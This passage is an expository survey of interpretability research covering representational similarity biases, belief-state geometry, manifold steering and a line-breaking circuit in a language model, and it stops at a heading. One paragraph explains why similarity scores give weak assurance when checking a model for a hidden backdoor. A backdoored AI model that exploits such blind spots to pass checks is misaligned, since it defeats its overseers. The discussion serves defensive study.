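Suppose a network must output two independent yes-or-no properties of its input, one easy to compute and one hard, and stores each on its own axis. The four stimuli lie at (±a, ±b), where the first sign gives the easy property and the second gives the hard one. With a² = 10 and b² = 1, the points form the corners of a long, thin rectangle. The network represents both properties perfectly, because a readout can recover either one by checking a single sign.

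We can compare this network with one that has only the easy feature, at (±a, 0), and one that has only the hard feature, at (0, ±b). The squared distances are below, and each row represents two of the six pairs of stimuli.

| Stimuli differ in | Network with both features | Easy feature only | Hard feature only |
|---|---|---|---|
| easy feature | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| hard feature | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| both | 44 | 40 | 4 |

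The distances in the network with both features correlate at 0.996 with those in the easy-only network and at −0.42 with those in the hard-only network. Someone who saw only these scores would think that the network hardly computes the hard feature.

The negative score comes partly from using so few stimuli. The easy-only and hard-only networks share no features, and they correlate at −0.5 with each other, so the score of −0.42 is only slightly above what an unrelated network would get. If a and b were equal, the network with both features would correlate at 0.5 with each of the others.

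Other measures give similar results. Linear CKA is 0.995 with the easy-only network and 0.10 with the hard-only one. The rank correlations are 0.87 and 0, and they stay the same however small the difference between a and b is, as long as a is larger.

### Trained networks have the same imbalance

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small feed-forward networks to compute two outputs from a list of 32 ones and zeros. The easy output was a copy of one input, and the hard output depended on whether the number of ones among four other inputs was odd. The networks computed both outputs perfectly on examples they had not seen in training.

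The researchers then used linear regression to measure how much of the variance in the activations each feature explained. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50 per cent and the hard feature about 5 per cent (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Representation biases*). This is roughly the same ten-to-one ratio as in the four-stimulus example.

The hard feature's small share of the variance still controlled the network's behaviour. Lampinen and colleagues estimated the difference in activations between inputs with and without a feature, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. Changing the activations this way for the hard feature reversed the network's answers about it without affecting answers about the easy feature, unless the change was extremely large. Changing them for the easy feature affected only answers about the easy feature. The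 hard feature required a smaller change because the activations for its two values were closer together.

A standard PCA plot would not have shown this. Along the first two principal components, the representations formed two clusters that corresponded to the easy feature, with no visible trace of the hard one. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly but identified the hard one only at chance level. It needed at least four components to do better.

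RSA was misleading too. Networks trained on both outputs looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy output and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained on several hard outputs looked more like networks trained on easy outputs computed from the same inputs than like other networks with exactly the same training. The results were similar with cosine distance, which ignores the length of the response vectors.

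### Why some features take up more variance

One cause is the order of learning, because networks usually learn simple features first and earlier features tend to take up more of the variance. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the hard feature before the easy one, the gap in variance narrowed, but the easy feature still took up more.

The other cause is that there are more ways to compute a hard feature. Take XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Network A might first compute "at least one" and "not both", then check that both hold. Network B might first compute "only the first" and "only the second", then check that either holds. Their intermediate activations are:

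| Inputs | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| 0, 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 1, 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 1, 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |

Network A gives the two middle inputs the same activations and puts the top and bottom ones furthest apart. Network B does the opposite. The other four distances are all equal, so the two tables of squared distances have a correlation of exactly −1, even though both networks compute XOR perfectly. Representations of a copied input vary less, because the natural ones are all equivalent up to a linear transformation.

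A network that mixes several such methods computes the hard feature along many directions, and a regression on the final yes-or-no value misses most of that computation. Lampinen and colleagues therefore repeated the regression with a separate label for every combination of the inputs relevant to the hard feature. The easy feature still explained much more variance than the hard one. When they also trained the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature explained slightly more variance.

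Factors other than complexity also affect how much variance a feature explains. Features present in 10 per cent of the training examples explained less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them. In transformers, features that the model had to report earlier in its output generally explained more. The bias towards simple features also had exceptions. In one experiment, image networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour first. An analyst therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that it always favours the simpler feature.

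The same problem may affect searches for individual features. Sparse autoencoders learn by minimising squared reconstruction error, which Lampinen and colleagues point out favours high-variance features. The learned dictionary may therefore omit lower-variance features that matter to the computation.

### Computing with encrypted numbers

In these experiments, a linear readout could still find the hard feature once somebody knew to look for it. Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it, to show that a system can compute without representing features in such a readable format.

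A toy version can add digits, dropping any tens. It encrypts 3 by adding a secret digit, 5, and storing 8. It encrypts 4 by adding another secret digit, 4, and also storing 8. The machine adds the stored digits and gets 6 after dropping the ten. Anyone who knows the secret digits can subtract their sum, 9, to get −3, which wraps round to 7. The machine has correctly added 3 and 4 even though it stored them as the same digit. If every number gets a fresh random secret digit, the distances between stored digits are unrelated to the original numbers, and representational similarity analysis would find no structure.

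This toy scheme can only add, but in 2009 Craig Gentry described an encryption scheme that supports arbitrary computations. The example shows that a system can compute with a variable without representing it in a form that an observer can recognise. Lampinen and colleagues do not suggest that trained networks encrypt their activations. They note that computing this way is too slow for many practical uses, which may hint at why learned systems tend towards simpler formats.

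### Useful but incomplete

Lampinen and colleagues still think representations are worth analysing. The easy feature in their networks is real and affects behaviour, and the networks with both outputs resemble the easy-only networks because the two share part of the computation. But they doubt that such analyses can readily give a complete understanding. They warn of a streetlight effect, in which researchers study the features that produce strong signals and neglect others that also matter.

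Differences in variance can affect which features a new classifier relies on. When Lampinen and colleagues trained classifiers on a network's activations, with easy and hard features that predicted the label equally well, the classifiers relied more on the easy feature if both were highly predictive. One could object that these differences are properties of the network and shouldn't count as a bias. Lampinen and colleagues are sympathetic to this objection, but reply that the bias lies in the conclusions people draw. An analyst who treats variance as a measure of importance will go wrong whether or not there is a good explanation for how the network uses variance.

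A better similarity measure may not solve the problem. Giving every direction equal weight would add noise, because the simple network needs only two dimensions for its two outputs and most of the others are irrelevant. Experiments that alter activations provide stronger evidence, but researchers generally use PCA, regression or clustering to choose what to alter, and these methods have the same bias. A strong intervention on one feature can also hide the contribution of another, so that only one mechanism seems to be at work. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible, then finding what causes each part of it. This is easy for a network with two outputs, but much harder for an animal or a language model.

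Neuroscientists face this problem too, because they often measure how well one animal's responses predict another's and treat the result as a noise ceiling, the best score any model could be expected to reach. But if two brains compute the same thing in incompatible ways, as the XOR networks do, some of the differences they treat as noise are part of the computation. A model could then reach the ceiling without performing that computation. Nobody yet knows whether brains have the same biases as the artificial networks.

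### Different distances for the same function

The two XOR networks used different intermediate steps. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that two networks can have different distance tables even when they use the same kind of code and differ only in an arbitrary choice of starting angle.

Their simplest case has four model neurons that respond to a direction on a circle. Each neuron's activation is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and the neuron's preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. If the preferred directions are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, a stimulus at any of these angles activates exactly one neuron, and the squared distance between any two of the four population responses is 2. If all the preferred directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each of the same four stimuli activates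 two neurons, at about 0.71 each, and neighbouring stimuli share one active neuron. The squared distance between the responses to neighbouring stimuli falls to 1, while the squared distance for opposite stimuli stays at 2.

A linear readout with adjusted weights recovers the direction perfectly in both cases. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove more generally that turning the preferred directions does not affect performance on any task that respects the symmetry, meaning that all directions are equally common and the task treats them alike, because it is equivalent to turning the stimuli. But the neurons are nonlinear, so this does not simply rotate the activation space, and the distances change.

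They found the same effect in 1,000 small networks trained to compress and reconstruct a single handwritten Japanese character, shown at 180 angles. The units of each network developed preferred angles, but these started from different points in different networks. The starting point had no clear effect on how well a network reconstructed the images, but the similarity between two networks, as measured by CKA, fell as the difference between their starting points grew, with a correlation of −0.91.

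The effect can be very small in a network with many broadly tuned units. With *n* units like those in the first example, where *n* is a multiple of four, the similarity of two stimuli can vary by at most (2/n) tan(π/n), which is 0.5 for four units but only about 0.0006 for 100. The variation remains larger if each unit responds to a narrow range of angles, or if training makes many units redundant. In one run, 15 units ended up with only four preferred directions among them. Whether the differences matter also depends on the task. In a system that reads text, it is useful to treat upright letters differently from sideways ones, so the choice of starting angle is not arbitrary.

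### Do large models converge?

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, arguing that as models improve, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even when they are trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text. Lampinen and colleagues offer two possible explanations for such convergence. All the models may give the most variance to the same easy features, or there may be real limits on which representations a learning system can compute efficiently or discover in training.

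Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, re-examined how much networks converge and found that several similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks are unrelated. With many units and few stimuli, some directions in one network match directions in the other by chance. If the activations are independent random numbers, with *d* units per network and *n* stimuli, linear CKA is about d/(n + d). For 1,024 stimuli, this is 0.2 with 256 units and 0.8 with 4,096. Real activations are not independent random numbers, so their chance level differs, but it also rises with width. The correlation between two distance tables is less vulnerable to this because its average over all possible shufflings of the stimuli is zero.

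Depth inflates the scores further, because researchers seldom know which layers of two models to compare, so they often compare every pair and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, while two 48-layer models have 2,304, and the highest of 2,304 chance scores will usually exceed the highest of 144. This affects RSA as much as any other measure.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues measure what chance alone would produce. They shuffle the stimuli for one network, so that its response to a picture of a dog might be paired with the other network's response to a caption about a bridge, and recompute the similarity. After many shuffles, for example 200, they set a threshold τ that only about 5 per cent of the scores exceed. If 1 is the highest possible score, a raw score *s* becomes

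s_cal = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.5 if the threshold τ is 0.2, and 0.2 if τ is 0.5. A perfect score remains 1. If the published score is the maximum over many pairs of layers, the method applies each shuffle to all the layers, finds the new maximum, and derives the threshold from these maxima.

They then repeated the earlier comparison on 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, using 1,024 images with matching text. Without calibration, CKA rose with the language model's ability, as Huh and colleagues had reported. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and reduced the correlation for a score based on Procrustes distance from 0.89 to 0.39. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the apparent convergence in overall geometry largely disappears, although the remaining correlations do not rule out some convergence.

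One kind of similarity, the overlap in nearest neighbours, survived calibration. For each stimulus, the researchers found its ten nearest neighbours in each model and computed the share that appeared in both lists. The overlap expected by chance is 10/1,023, or about 1 per cent, whatever the width of the networks. The correlation between overlap and ability stayed near 0.85 after calibration, and a comparison of video and language models gave a similar result when the video models were large enough. A version of CKA that emphasises short distances showed no alignment after calibration. The models are increasingly alike in which items they place close together, but not in how close those items are. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

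Lin (2023) gives an independent reason to focus on neighbours in *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond*, arguing that differences among large distances matter little because a system can already tell those stimuli apart almost perfectly. But comparing neighbours can miss a low-variance feature. In the four-stimulus example, each point's nearest neighbour in the network with both features is the one with the same easy feature, just as in the easy-only network. The network with both features therefore scores 1 against the easy-only network and 0 against the hard-only one. Calibration would not fix this, because it corrects for chance similarity and the shared easy feature is real. The agreement between large models could still come mostly from simple or common features.

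### What one can infer from a score

If two systems' tables of Euclidean distances match exactly, their responses differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a shift. Any linear readout that works for one system will then work for the other with adjusted weights. This holds only for the stimuli in the comparison.

A score close to 1 does not show that the same conclusion holds approximately. In the four-stimulus example, an entire feature accounts for only the difference between 0.996 and 1. A score that stays high after calibration does show that two systems share some structure, most likely in the features with the most variance, but not that they perform the same computations or that one represents everything the other does.

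A low score shows that the two systems' responses to these stimuli have different geometries according to the chosen measure. It doesn't show that the systems do different things or that either lacks information. The XOR networks and the rotated codes are counterexamples, as are the recurrent networks that had the same arrangement of fixed points but different geometries. Researchers need to test behaviour before claiming that the systems function differently, and to try decoding the information before claiming that it is missing.

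An analyst who already knows the dominant feature can make a comparison more informative by holding that feature constant across the stimuli and looking at the distances that remain. In the four-stimulus example, this means comparing two stimuli with the same easy feature. Their squared distance is 4 in the network with both features and 0 in the easy-only network, a difference that the distances of 40 and 44 would otherwise obscure. The analyst doesn't have to know the hard feature in advance, but does have to distinguish its effect from noise.

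A developer might use RSA to compare a new model with a trusted one, for instance to look for a backdoor, but a high similarity score would be weak reassurance. If the comparison includes no input with the trigger, the model's response to the trigger can't affect the score. Even with a few such inputs, a behaviour that was rare in training may account for very little of the variance.

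## Do curved structures inside language models cause what they do?

A language model's activations for the seven weekdays can form a clear circle even if no later layer uses it. Neighbouring days occur in similar sentences, so training may place them close together for that reason alone. An accurate linear probe doesn't show that later layers use the circle either.

To test whether a curved structure causes a model's behaviour, a researcher has to change the activations. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) describes two ways to do this: activation patching, the replacement method researchers also use to find circuits, and causal scrubbing. Causal scrubbing is stricter because it tests whether the model's behaviour stays the same under interventions that leave the supposed variable unchanged. To test a claim about shape, the researcher also has to compare routes between the same two points.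 For example, she could move the activation from Monday to Thursday along the circle that represents the days of the week, then repeat the move by another route. The outputs along the two routes should differ as the shape predicts. Otherwise, the experiment shows only that the end points matter.

### Circles of days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues studied circles of this kind for weekdays and months in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). A circle suits questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" because the answer lies four sevenths of a turn further round. A single straight direction would fit badly because it doesn't loop back from Sunday to Monday. According to *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026), the 2024 study also intervened by replacing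 the model's own representation with points on the circle.

Researchers have since reported many other curved structures. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an overview by Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, lists loops for numbers and curves for years and for a character's position in a line of text. Most such findings began as descriptions of a shape, but for one family of shapes, researchers can predict the shape from theory before looking for it.

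### Probabilities in a triangle

The theory concerns hidden Markov processes, which move between a few unobserved states and emit a token at each move. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a process that prints 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. We can call its three states Z (about to print 0), O (about to print 1) and R (about to print a random digit).

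An observer who knows the rules but starts watching partway through gives each state a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first token is 0. State Z always prints 0, R does so half the time and O never does, so the process was twice as likely to be in Z as in R. It has since moved from Z to O or from R to Z, so the observer's probabilities are now 2/3 for O and 1/3 for Z. If the next token is 1, only O could have printed it, so the process must now be in R.

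This list of probabilities is called a belief state. Written as a row vector η, it changes with each new token x by the rule

η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**)

where entry (i, j) of the matrix T(x) is the probability that state i prints x and moves to state j, and **1** is a column of ones. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Two belief states can give the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for the one after it. After "01", the process is certainly in state R, while after "10" it is equally likely to be in Z or O. The next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both cases, but the one after that is certainly 0 in the first case and is 1 with probability 3/4 in the second. A model that kept only its next-token prediction would lose this distinction and predict the later token less accurately.

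With three states, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer only on tokens from a process called Mess3, in which the ideal observer's belief states form an intricate fractal. When they fitted a linear map from the transformer's 64-dimensional residual stream to the correct probabilities, the fractal appeared. It emerged gradually during training and also appeared in held-out data. When they fitted the map to belief states shuffled among the inputs, it sent every point to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting procedure alone did not produce the fractal.

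In another process, many different belief states give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states well (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-token predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). The belief-state geometry appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all the layers. The network didn't have to represent belief states linearly, since someone had built a transformer by hand that solves this task without doing so.

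Shai and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested whether the network uses these representations to update its probabilities. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) studies the mechanism and interprets attention as moving information within the space of beliefs.

### The sharpest picture had almost no effect

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (November 2026) ran the missing causal test on the original Mess3 network. They used an ordinary regression probe to find the plane containing the triangle, moved the activations within that plane, and compared the network's next-token probabilities with those implied by the new belief state. The edits had virtually no effect, even though the probe recovered the fractal almost perfectly.

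The reason lies in how regression assigns weights. For each principal component of the activations, the weight is

w = c / (σ² + λ/n)

where c is the component's covariance with the target, σ² its variance and n the number of examples. The penalty λ is zero in ordinary regression. Suppose one component has variance 4 and covariance 1, and another has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. Their weights are 0.25 and 10, so the probe relies mainly on a component that hardly varies. An edit based on this probe pushes the activations almost entirely along that component, and the network may not respond to it at all. In ridge regression, λ is positive. If λ/n is 0.1, the weights become 0.24 and 0.01.

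In the Mess3 network, the ordinary probe put more than 90 per cent of its squared weight on a single direction with almost no variance. The researchers then fitted ridge probes with a range of penalties and chose the one that steered best. Its error in recovering the belief states was about 40 times as large as the ordinary probe's, and its triangle was visibly distorted, but its steering error was about 110 times smaller. Its plane was also fairly close to one found by a separate method that optimised the effects of interventions.

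So this network uses something like the ideal observer's probabilities, but not along the directions that decode them best. Testing the probe on new data would not have revealed this, because the ordinary probe also decoded better on new data. In Llama 2 7B, an ordinary probe for people's birth years failed in the same way, and edits along its direction did no better than leaving the model unedited.

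This low-variance direction did nothing, unlike the low-variance feature that Lampinen and colleagues found to control the output, so the danger here is the opposite.

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, extended the causal evidence to pairs of processes that respond to each other's outputs. Their transformer kept its probabilities for each process in a separate subspace, which takes fewer dimensions than tracking every combination. For example, it takes 10 dimensions instead of 26 when each process has three states and one can send the other three possible signals. Replacing the belief about one process with a belief from a different sequence closed about 98 per cent of the gap between no effect and the ideal prediction. Mixing the old and new beliefs gave intermediate predictions, which suggests that the network had learned a continuous relation between beliefs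 and outputs rather than memorised cases. They could not steer some of the processes they tried effectively.

Evidence from large models is weaker and consists mostly of decoding. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that probes could read the belief states of 40 hidden Markov processes from Qwen3.5-9B while it processed their output in a prompt. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trained a model on text closer to ordinary language, shaped by a hidden variable with eight states. A probe on the model's best layer identified the current state 57.7 per cent of the time, against 76.2 per cent for an ideal observer. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B, a model trained on ordinary text, without specifying in advance which beliefs to look for. It found 13 candidate clusters, but decoding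 and intervention supported the same conclusion for only one of them.

### Following the curve from Monday to Thursday

The most detailed comparison of routes is the manifold-steering study that Wurgaft and colleagues, several of whom work at Goodfire, published in May 2026. They asked Llama 3.1 8B simple questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. They recorded the residual stream at layer 28, at the last token before the answer, and averaged the activations of all questions with the same correct answer. This gave one average point for each weekday, month, letter and age. After reducing the activations to 64 principal components, they drew a smooth curve, called a spline, through the average points. For weekdays and months, the curve closed into a loop.

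They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. Asked a question whose answer is Friday, the model gives most of the probability to Friday and some to Thursday and Saturday. Average outputs for neighbouring days therefore resemble each other, and the seven averages also form a loop. To measure the difference between two lists of probabilities p and q, the researchers used the Hellinger distance,

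d(p, q) = |√p − √q| / √2

where √p is the list of square roots. It is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists that do not overlap.

Distances along the two curves agreed closely. The last two columns of the table show the total distance from the model's natural outputs in the steering experiment described below, so lower is better.

| Task | Correlation with distances along the output curve: along the activation curve | Straight through activation space | Departure from natural outputs: steering along the curve | Steering in a straight line |
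|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The correlations are less impressive than they look, especially for letters and ages. The researchers supplied the order of the letters and drew both curves through them in that order, so distance along either curve grows with the number of letters passed. Two curves drawn through random points in the same order would also give a correlation close to 1 if the gaps between neighbours were fairly even.

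The steering experiment is better evidence. For a pair of days such as Tuesday and Friday, the researchers chose 50 points along the activation curve and 50 along the straight line between the two days' average activations. At each point they replaced the model's activation, ran the remaining layers and recorded the output, averaged over 16 prompts. Probability moved steadily from each day to the next along the curve, but jumped between non-adjacent days along the straight line, which the researchers call teleportation. Near the middle of the straight line, unrelated words sometimes received more probability than any single day.

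A flat circle with the twelve months spaced evenly around it shows why. A straight line from January to July runs through the centre and comes close to none of the other months. January is the nearest month until the centre, where all twelve are equally near, and July is the nearest after it. On a circle of the seven days of the week, Tuesday and Wednesday are the nearest days for only the middle 29 per cent of a straight line from Monday to Thursday, compared with 67 per cent of the arc. The line also comes within 0.22 of a radius of the centre, where the activation points only weakly towards any day. The model's curves can bend through more dimensions than a flat circle does, so the days in between may be nearest for even less of a straight line.

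Wurgaft and colleagues obtained similar results with an arrangement that the model could only have learned from the prompt. They assigned unrelated words to the squares of a five-by-five grid and gave the model 2,048 words from a random walk across it. They then fitted a curved sheet to the activations. Moving along one dimension of the sheet changed the predicted position along one axis of the grid and barely changed it along the other.

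They also trained a small recurrent network to predict video frames of a car in a valley. Steering its activations along their curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering in a straight line produced blurred cars and sudden jumps. These pictures are good evidence because the network's own decoder produced them. The researchers also reported a correlation of 0.99 between the two curves, but this isn't good evidence because they calculated the "output" probabilities from distances between activations.

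### Working backwards from the output

If many different activations can produce the same output, a path through activation space that gives natural outputs might not follow the natural activations. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore ran the experiment in reverse. They chose a path along the output curve, then used an optimiser to find activations that would produce it, starting the search from the straight line.

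The routes it found bent towards the activation curve. On a scale where 1 means that a route lies exactly on the curve, the optimised routes scored 0.77 for weekdays, 0.75 for months, 0.78 for letters and 0.47 for ages, while the straight lines scored between 0.23 and 0.42. The agreement is substantial but incomplete, and it is weakest for ages.

Two choices may have helped the search find curved paths. The search could change only the 32 components in which the activations vary most, which ruled out solutions elsewhere. For every task except weekdays, the researchers also added a small penalty that kept the length of the activation vector close to that of the end points. A straight line between two vectors of equal length passes through shorter ones, so this penalty favours a curved path. The weekday result is the least confounded of the four because its search did not use the penalty.

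### A mean, a spread and a bent path

In *The Shape of Beliefs* (February 2026), Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues studied a quantity that, unlike the day of the week, can take many intermediate values. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one approximated the same bell curve. Its activations traced one curved line as the mean changed and another as the standard deviation changed.

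The researchers then tried to move the model's prediction from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. Halfway along the straight line from the average activation for 300 to the average for 700, the prediction was much too spread out. Following the curve changed the mean and kept the spread much closer to 100. For comparison, an equal mixture of bell curves centred on 300 and 700 has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of about 224. The researchers knew which output each edit should produce, so they had a specific standard for success.

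The model's output widens in a similar way without intervention. When the numbers in the prompt switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to 700, the model's mean soon followed, but its spread grew and took about 300 more numbers to settle. High uncertainty is thus a normal response to conflicting evidence. The straight-line edit is flawed because it also changes the spread, which the researcher meant to leave alone.

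### Finding a route without labels

The spline method requires someone to label the prompts and decide whether the answers form a line or a loop. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, tried to avoid both. They trained a small network to give each activation a code, so that distances between codes matched distances between the model's outputs. They then searched for the shortest route by this measure, which treats activations that lead to the same output as close together. The researcher doesn't have to label individual prompts but still has to list the possible answers.

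They tested the method on the same four tasks. Its outputs were closer to natural ones than those of the better rival method, by 12 times on weekdays and 2.4 times on months. On letters and ages its outputs were less natural than its rivals', but it still moved the model firmly to the target. At the end of a route between two ages, the target age had a probability of 0.78, compared with 0.14 for the other methods, although the route had passed through only 14 per cent of the ages in between. An intervention can therefore control the answer well without following the natural order.

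The comparison also raises doubts about the earlier study. When Oozeer and colleagues reran the labelled spline and the straight line, the two scored almost the same. Both departed from natural outputs by 0.101 on weekdays, and the spline did slightly better on letters and slightly worse on months and ages.

A difference in procedure may explain part of this. In the original experiment, steering along the curve changed only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of each prompt's activation, while straight-line steering replaced the entire activation with an average. The straight-line outputs could have been less natural partly because the edit removed more of the information specific to each prompt. In the rerun, both methods changed only the 64 components, and the advantage of steering along the curve disappeared.

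The rerun is not a clean refutation, though, because it used an instruction-tuned version of the model and its edits often failed. In the weekday task, the model's most probable next token was a weekday at fewer than 5 per cent of the stops along either route. Two routes that hardly affect the answer will look alike. The label-free method has a similar problem, because it replaced all 4,096 numbers in the activation while the other methods changed 64 components. Isolating the effect of the route would require every method to replace the same part of the activation.

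### Does the model use the whole shape?

Even a perfectly controlled version of these experiments could succeed without the model using the curve's shape. The spline passes exactly through the average activation for every day, so a path along it from Monday to Thursday includes the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday. The model could respond correctly at each of these averages by recognising seven separate points. A useful control would be a zigzag of straight segments through the same averages in the same order. If it worked as well as the spline, that would show that the order of the points matters and the smooth curve between them does not. The experiments with bell curves and with the car are less open to this objection, because their intermediate values are meaningful in themselves.

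Wurgaft and colleagues chose a late layer, layer 28 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, because the model has done most of its computation by then. The curve at that layer represents the answer, so moving along it shows how the last few layers turn a nearly finished answer into words, but not whether the model reached "Friday" by rotating a circle through four sevenths of a turn. They leave controlling such intermediate steps to future work.

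To test whether a model needs the curvature for a task, a researcher could flatten the curve while keeping the points distinguishable, then see whether the model still answers correctly. If it did, the curvature would be unnecessary for that task, even though following the curve helps with steering.

In all four language tasks, the experimenters chose concepts with a familiar order, and the possible answers were the concepts themselves. These published tests are much narrower than Goodfire's claim that this kind of geometry is essential to understanding, controlling and debugging models in general, which it has a commercial interest in making. Wurgaft and colleagues name refusal and flattery as future cases. Those behaviours are spread over many words instead of one, and nobody has a list of their values to put in order, so a researcher would first have to discover what varies along the curve.

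## Are manifolds an alternative to features and circuits, or another description of them?

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to start a new line in text wrapped at a fixed width. The paper describes this computation first as a circuit of features and then as a set of curves that the model rotates and combines. Because both descriptions cover the same computation, the study is a good test of whether one can replace the other.

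### Ten features or one curve

A person can see when a line is nearly full, but a model receives only tokens, with no labels giving their lengths. To predict a line break, it has to count the characters since the last break, infer the width limit from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. In the study's main example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42, which leaves eight. The next word, "aluminum" with a full stop, needs ten including the space before it, so the model should start a new line.

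Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the line breaks with high probability at every width.

They first trained a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once, to learn a dictionary of 10 million features. They then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features raised or lowered the activity of others on a particular prompt. In the "aluminum" example, features for the width of the previous line and the position in the current line activated features for the distance to the limit. These combined with features for the planned next word to activate a feature that favours a line break.

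Ten features tracked the position in the line. Each was active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges grew wider further along the line. At most counts two features were active, and their relative strengths gave a more exact position. The features resemble place cells, neurons in mice and other mammals that each fire when the animal is in a particular place.

For the geometric description, the researchers averaged the activations after an early layer for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six components captured 95 per cent of the variance. The averages lay in order of count along a curve that twists through these six dimensions, and a single number gives the position along it. When the researchers rebuilt the activations from the ten features alone, the averages followed almost the same curve, with slight kinks near the features' directions.

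A linear probe could read the count with an R² of 0.985, but the model may still store it along a curve. A curve can keep neighbouring counts distinguishable while all the vectors have similar lengths. On a straight line, 150 evenly spaced points need either very long vectors at one end or very small gaps between neighbours.

Squeezing such a curve into six dimensions makes it ripple. Nearby counts have similar vectors, more distant counts have opposed vectors, and counts even further apart have slightly similar vectors again. In terms of superposition, these ripples are interference between features that share too few dimensions. But the overlap between neighbours is also useful, because the model should treat 42 characters much like 43.

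### Rotating one curve against another

The model stores the width of each finished line on the newline token at its end, again as a curve. To find out how close the current line is to the limit, it has to compare the two curves, and it does this with attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention in each layer. How much a head copies from an earlier token depends on a score

hᵀMg

where h is the current token's activation vector, g is the earlier token's and M is a matrix fixed by training.

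A simplified version with circles shows how this can work. Suppose the model places a count of *i* characters at an angle of 2*i* degrees on a circle, and a line width of *k* at 2*k* degrees. If M rotates the first circle by 10 degrees, the score is

cos(2(k − i − 5)°)

The score is highest when exactly five characters are left, whether the limit is 50 or 120. If counts were stored on a straight line, the score would be a multiple of *i* × *k*. It would then be larger for a line of text with 60 of 120 characters filled than for one with 45 of 50 filled, although the second is much closer to its limit.

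Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Haiku that align the two curves in this way, with a small offset. These "boundary heads" attend strongly to the previous newline when the current line is almost full. A single head's output is ambiguous, just as the circle produces the same score for 0 and 10 characters left. One head could not distinguish 5 characters left from 17. The model therefore uses several heads with different offsets, and their outputs sum to a smooth two-dimensional curve. After finding the first boundary head, the researchers correctly predicted from the geometry that there had to be others.

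In the last step, the model represents the number of characters left and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, a boundary derived from the averages achieved an AUC of 0.91, meaning it ranked the line break higher in 91 per cent of random pairs of one true line break and one other position. Part of the error came from the model's uncertainty about the next word.

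### Removing and replacing the count

The researchers tested the count subspace in two ways. First, they set the activity in it to zero at one early layer. This made the model's predictions much worse when the next token was a newline but had little effect otherwise. They compared this with removing random subspaces of the same size.

Second, they changed the model's stored count. At the end of the "aluminum" prompt, they subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for another count, in three neighbouring early layers. They also adjusted the count at the preceding token so that the two were consistent. Changing only the six dimensions of the count subspace was enough to alter whether the model started a new line.

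Both experiments show that the model uses these six dimensions, but they don't favour either description. The ten features lie close to the same subspace, so one could have predicted the same results from the features alone. The replacement test also used only 150 average points. Like the experiments that moved activations between weekdays, it doesn't show that the model needs a smooth curve between the points. The weights are better evidence for the rotation, because a boundary head's matrices aligned the two curves and those of a random head in the same layer did not.

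### Three lessons from the line-breaking study

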